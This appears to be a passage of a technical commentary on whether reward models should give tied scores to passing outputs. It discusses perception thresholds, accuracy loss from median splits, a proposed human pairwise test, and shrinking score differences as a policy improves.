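Viswanathan and colleagues draw a sound distinction, but it settles the dispute only if quality comes in distinct levels and developers know which outputs are on the same level. They defend the first assumption by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. But differences too small to notice can add up to one that people do notice. Suppose people notice a difference only when it exceeds 1.5 points, and three essays have true qualities of 0, 1 and 2. People would call the first and second equal, and the second and third equal, yet prefer the third to the first, so no division into levels fits all three judgements.

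Distinct score levels suit subject deformity better than essay quality. With a strict enough pass mark for deformity, an output that passes would need no further improvement in that respect. But two essays may both deserve a pass although one is clearer, better argued or more original, and tied scores would not train a writing model to favour the better one.

Matching a prompt can be pass/fail or a matter of degree. A video either shows a red car or it doesn't, but it can capture "a melancholy autumn street" more or less well. Giving all passing videos the same score is safer for the first kind of request than for the second.

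Choosing the wrong number of levels is harmful even where levels exist. When Viswanathan and colleagues split each prompt's scores at the median, Skywork V1's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones fell from 99.2% to 67.6%. Their clustering method avoids most of this loss, but they acknowledge that the method could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach.

The human comparison of passing pairs suggested earlier can also show whether the way a reward model ranks passing outputs is worth keeping. Developers would count how often people prefer the higher-scoring output. If they prefer it about half the time, the score differences are noise and flattening them loses nothing. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the differences contain some signal. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the test can distinguish the two cases. An even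 split could also mean that people have opposite tastes, but the scores still wouldn't predict what people prefer on average.

When the differences are partly signal, it is best to shrink them without removing them. If a quarter of the variance in passing outputs' scores reflects quality and the rest is independent error, the best linear estimate of the real difference between two passing outputs is a quarter of the difference in their scores. A win-tie loss also shrinks the differences, but how much depends largely on the share of ties in the training data. Developers could adjust that share to match the result of the test.

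The right amount of shrinking also changes as the policy improves. Suppose quality is continuous and evenly spread among the policy's outputs. If half of them pass, the distinction between pass and fail accounts for 75% of the variation in quality. At a pass rate of 90% it accounts for 27%, and at 99% for only 3%. Giving all passes the same score therefore loses little information early in training, but later it could hide nearly all the differences the policy might still learn from.

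*CARE* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards that developers update during training. Errors accumulate on outputs that repeatedly score among the highest, so a reward model has to stay accurate on the top-scoring outputs as the policy improves and those outputs change. With pass/fail labels, developers could try to maintain that accuracy by labelling the policy's newer outputs against a stricter standard. Some outputs that used to pass would then fail, and the reward model would learn to distinguish them from the better ones.
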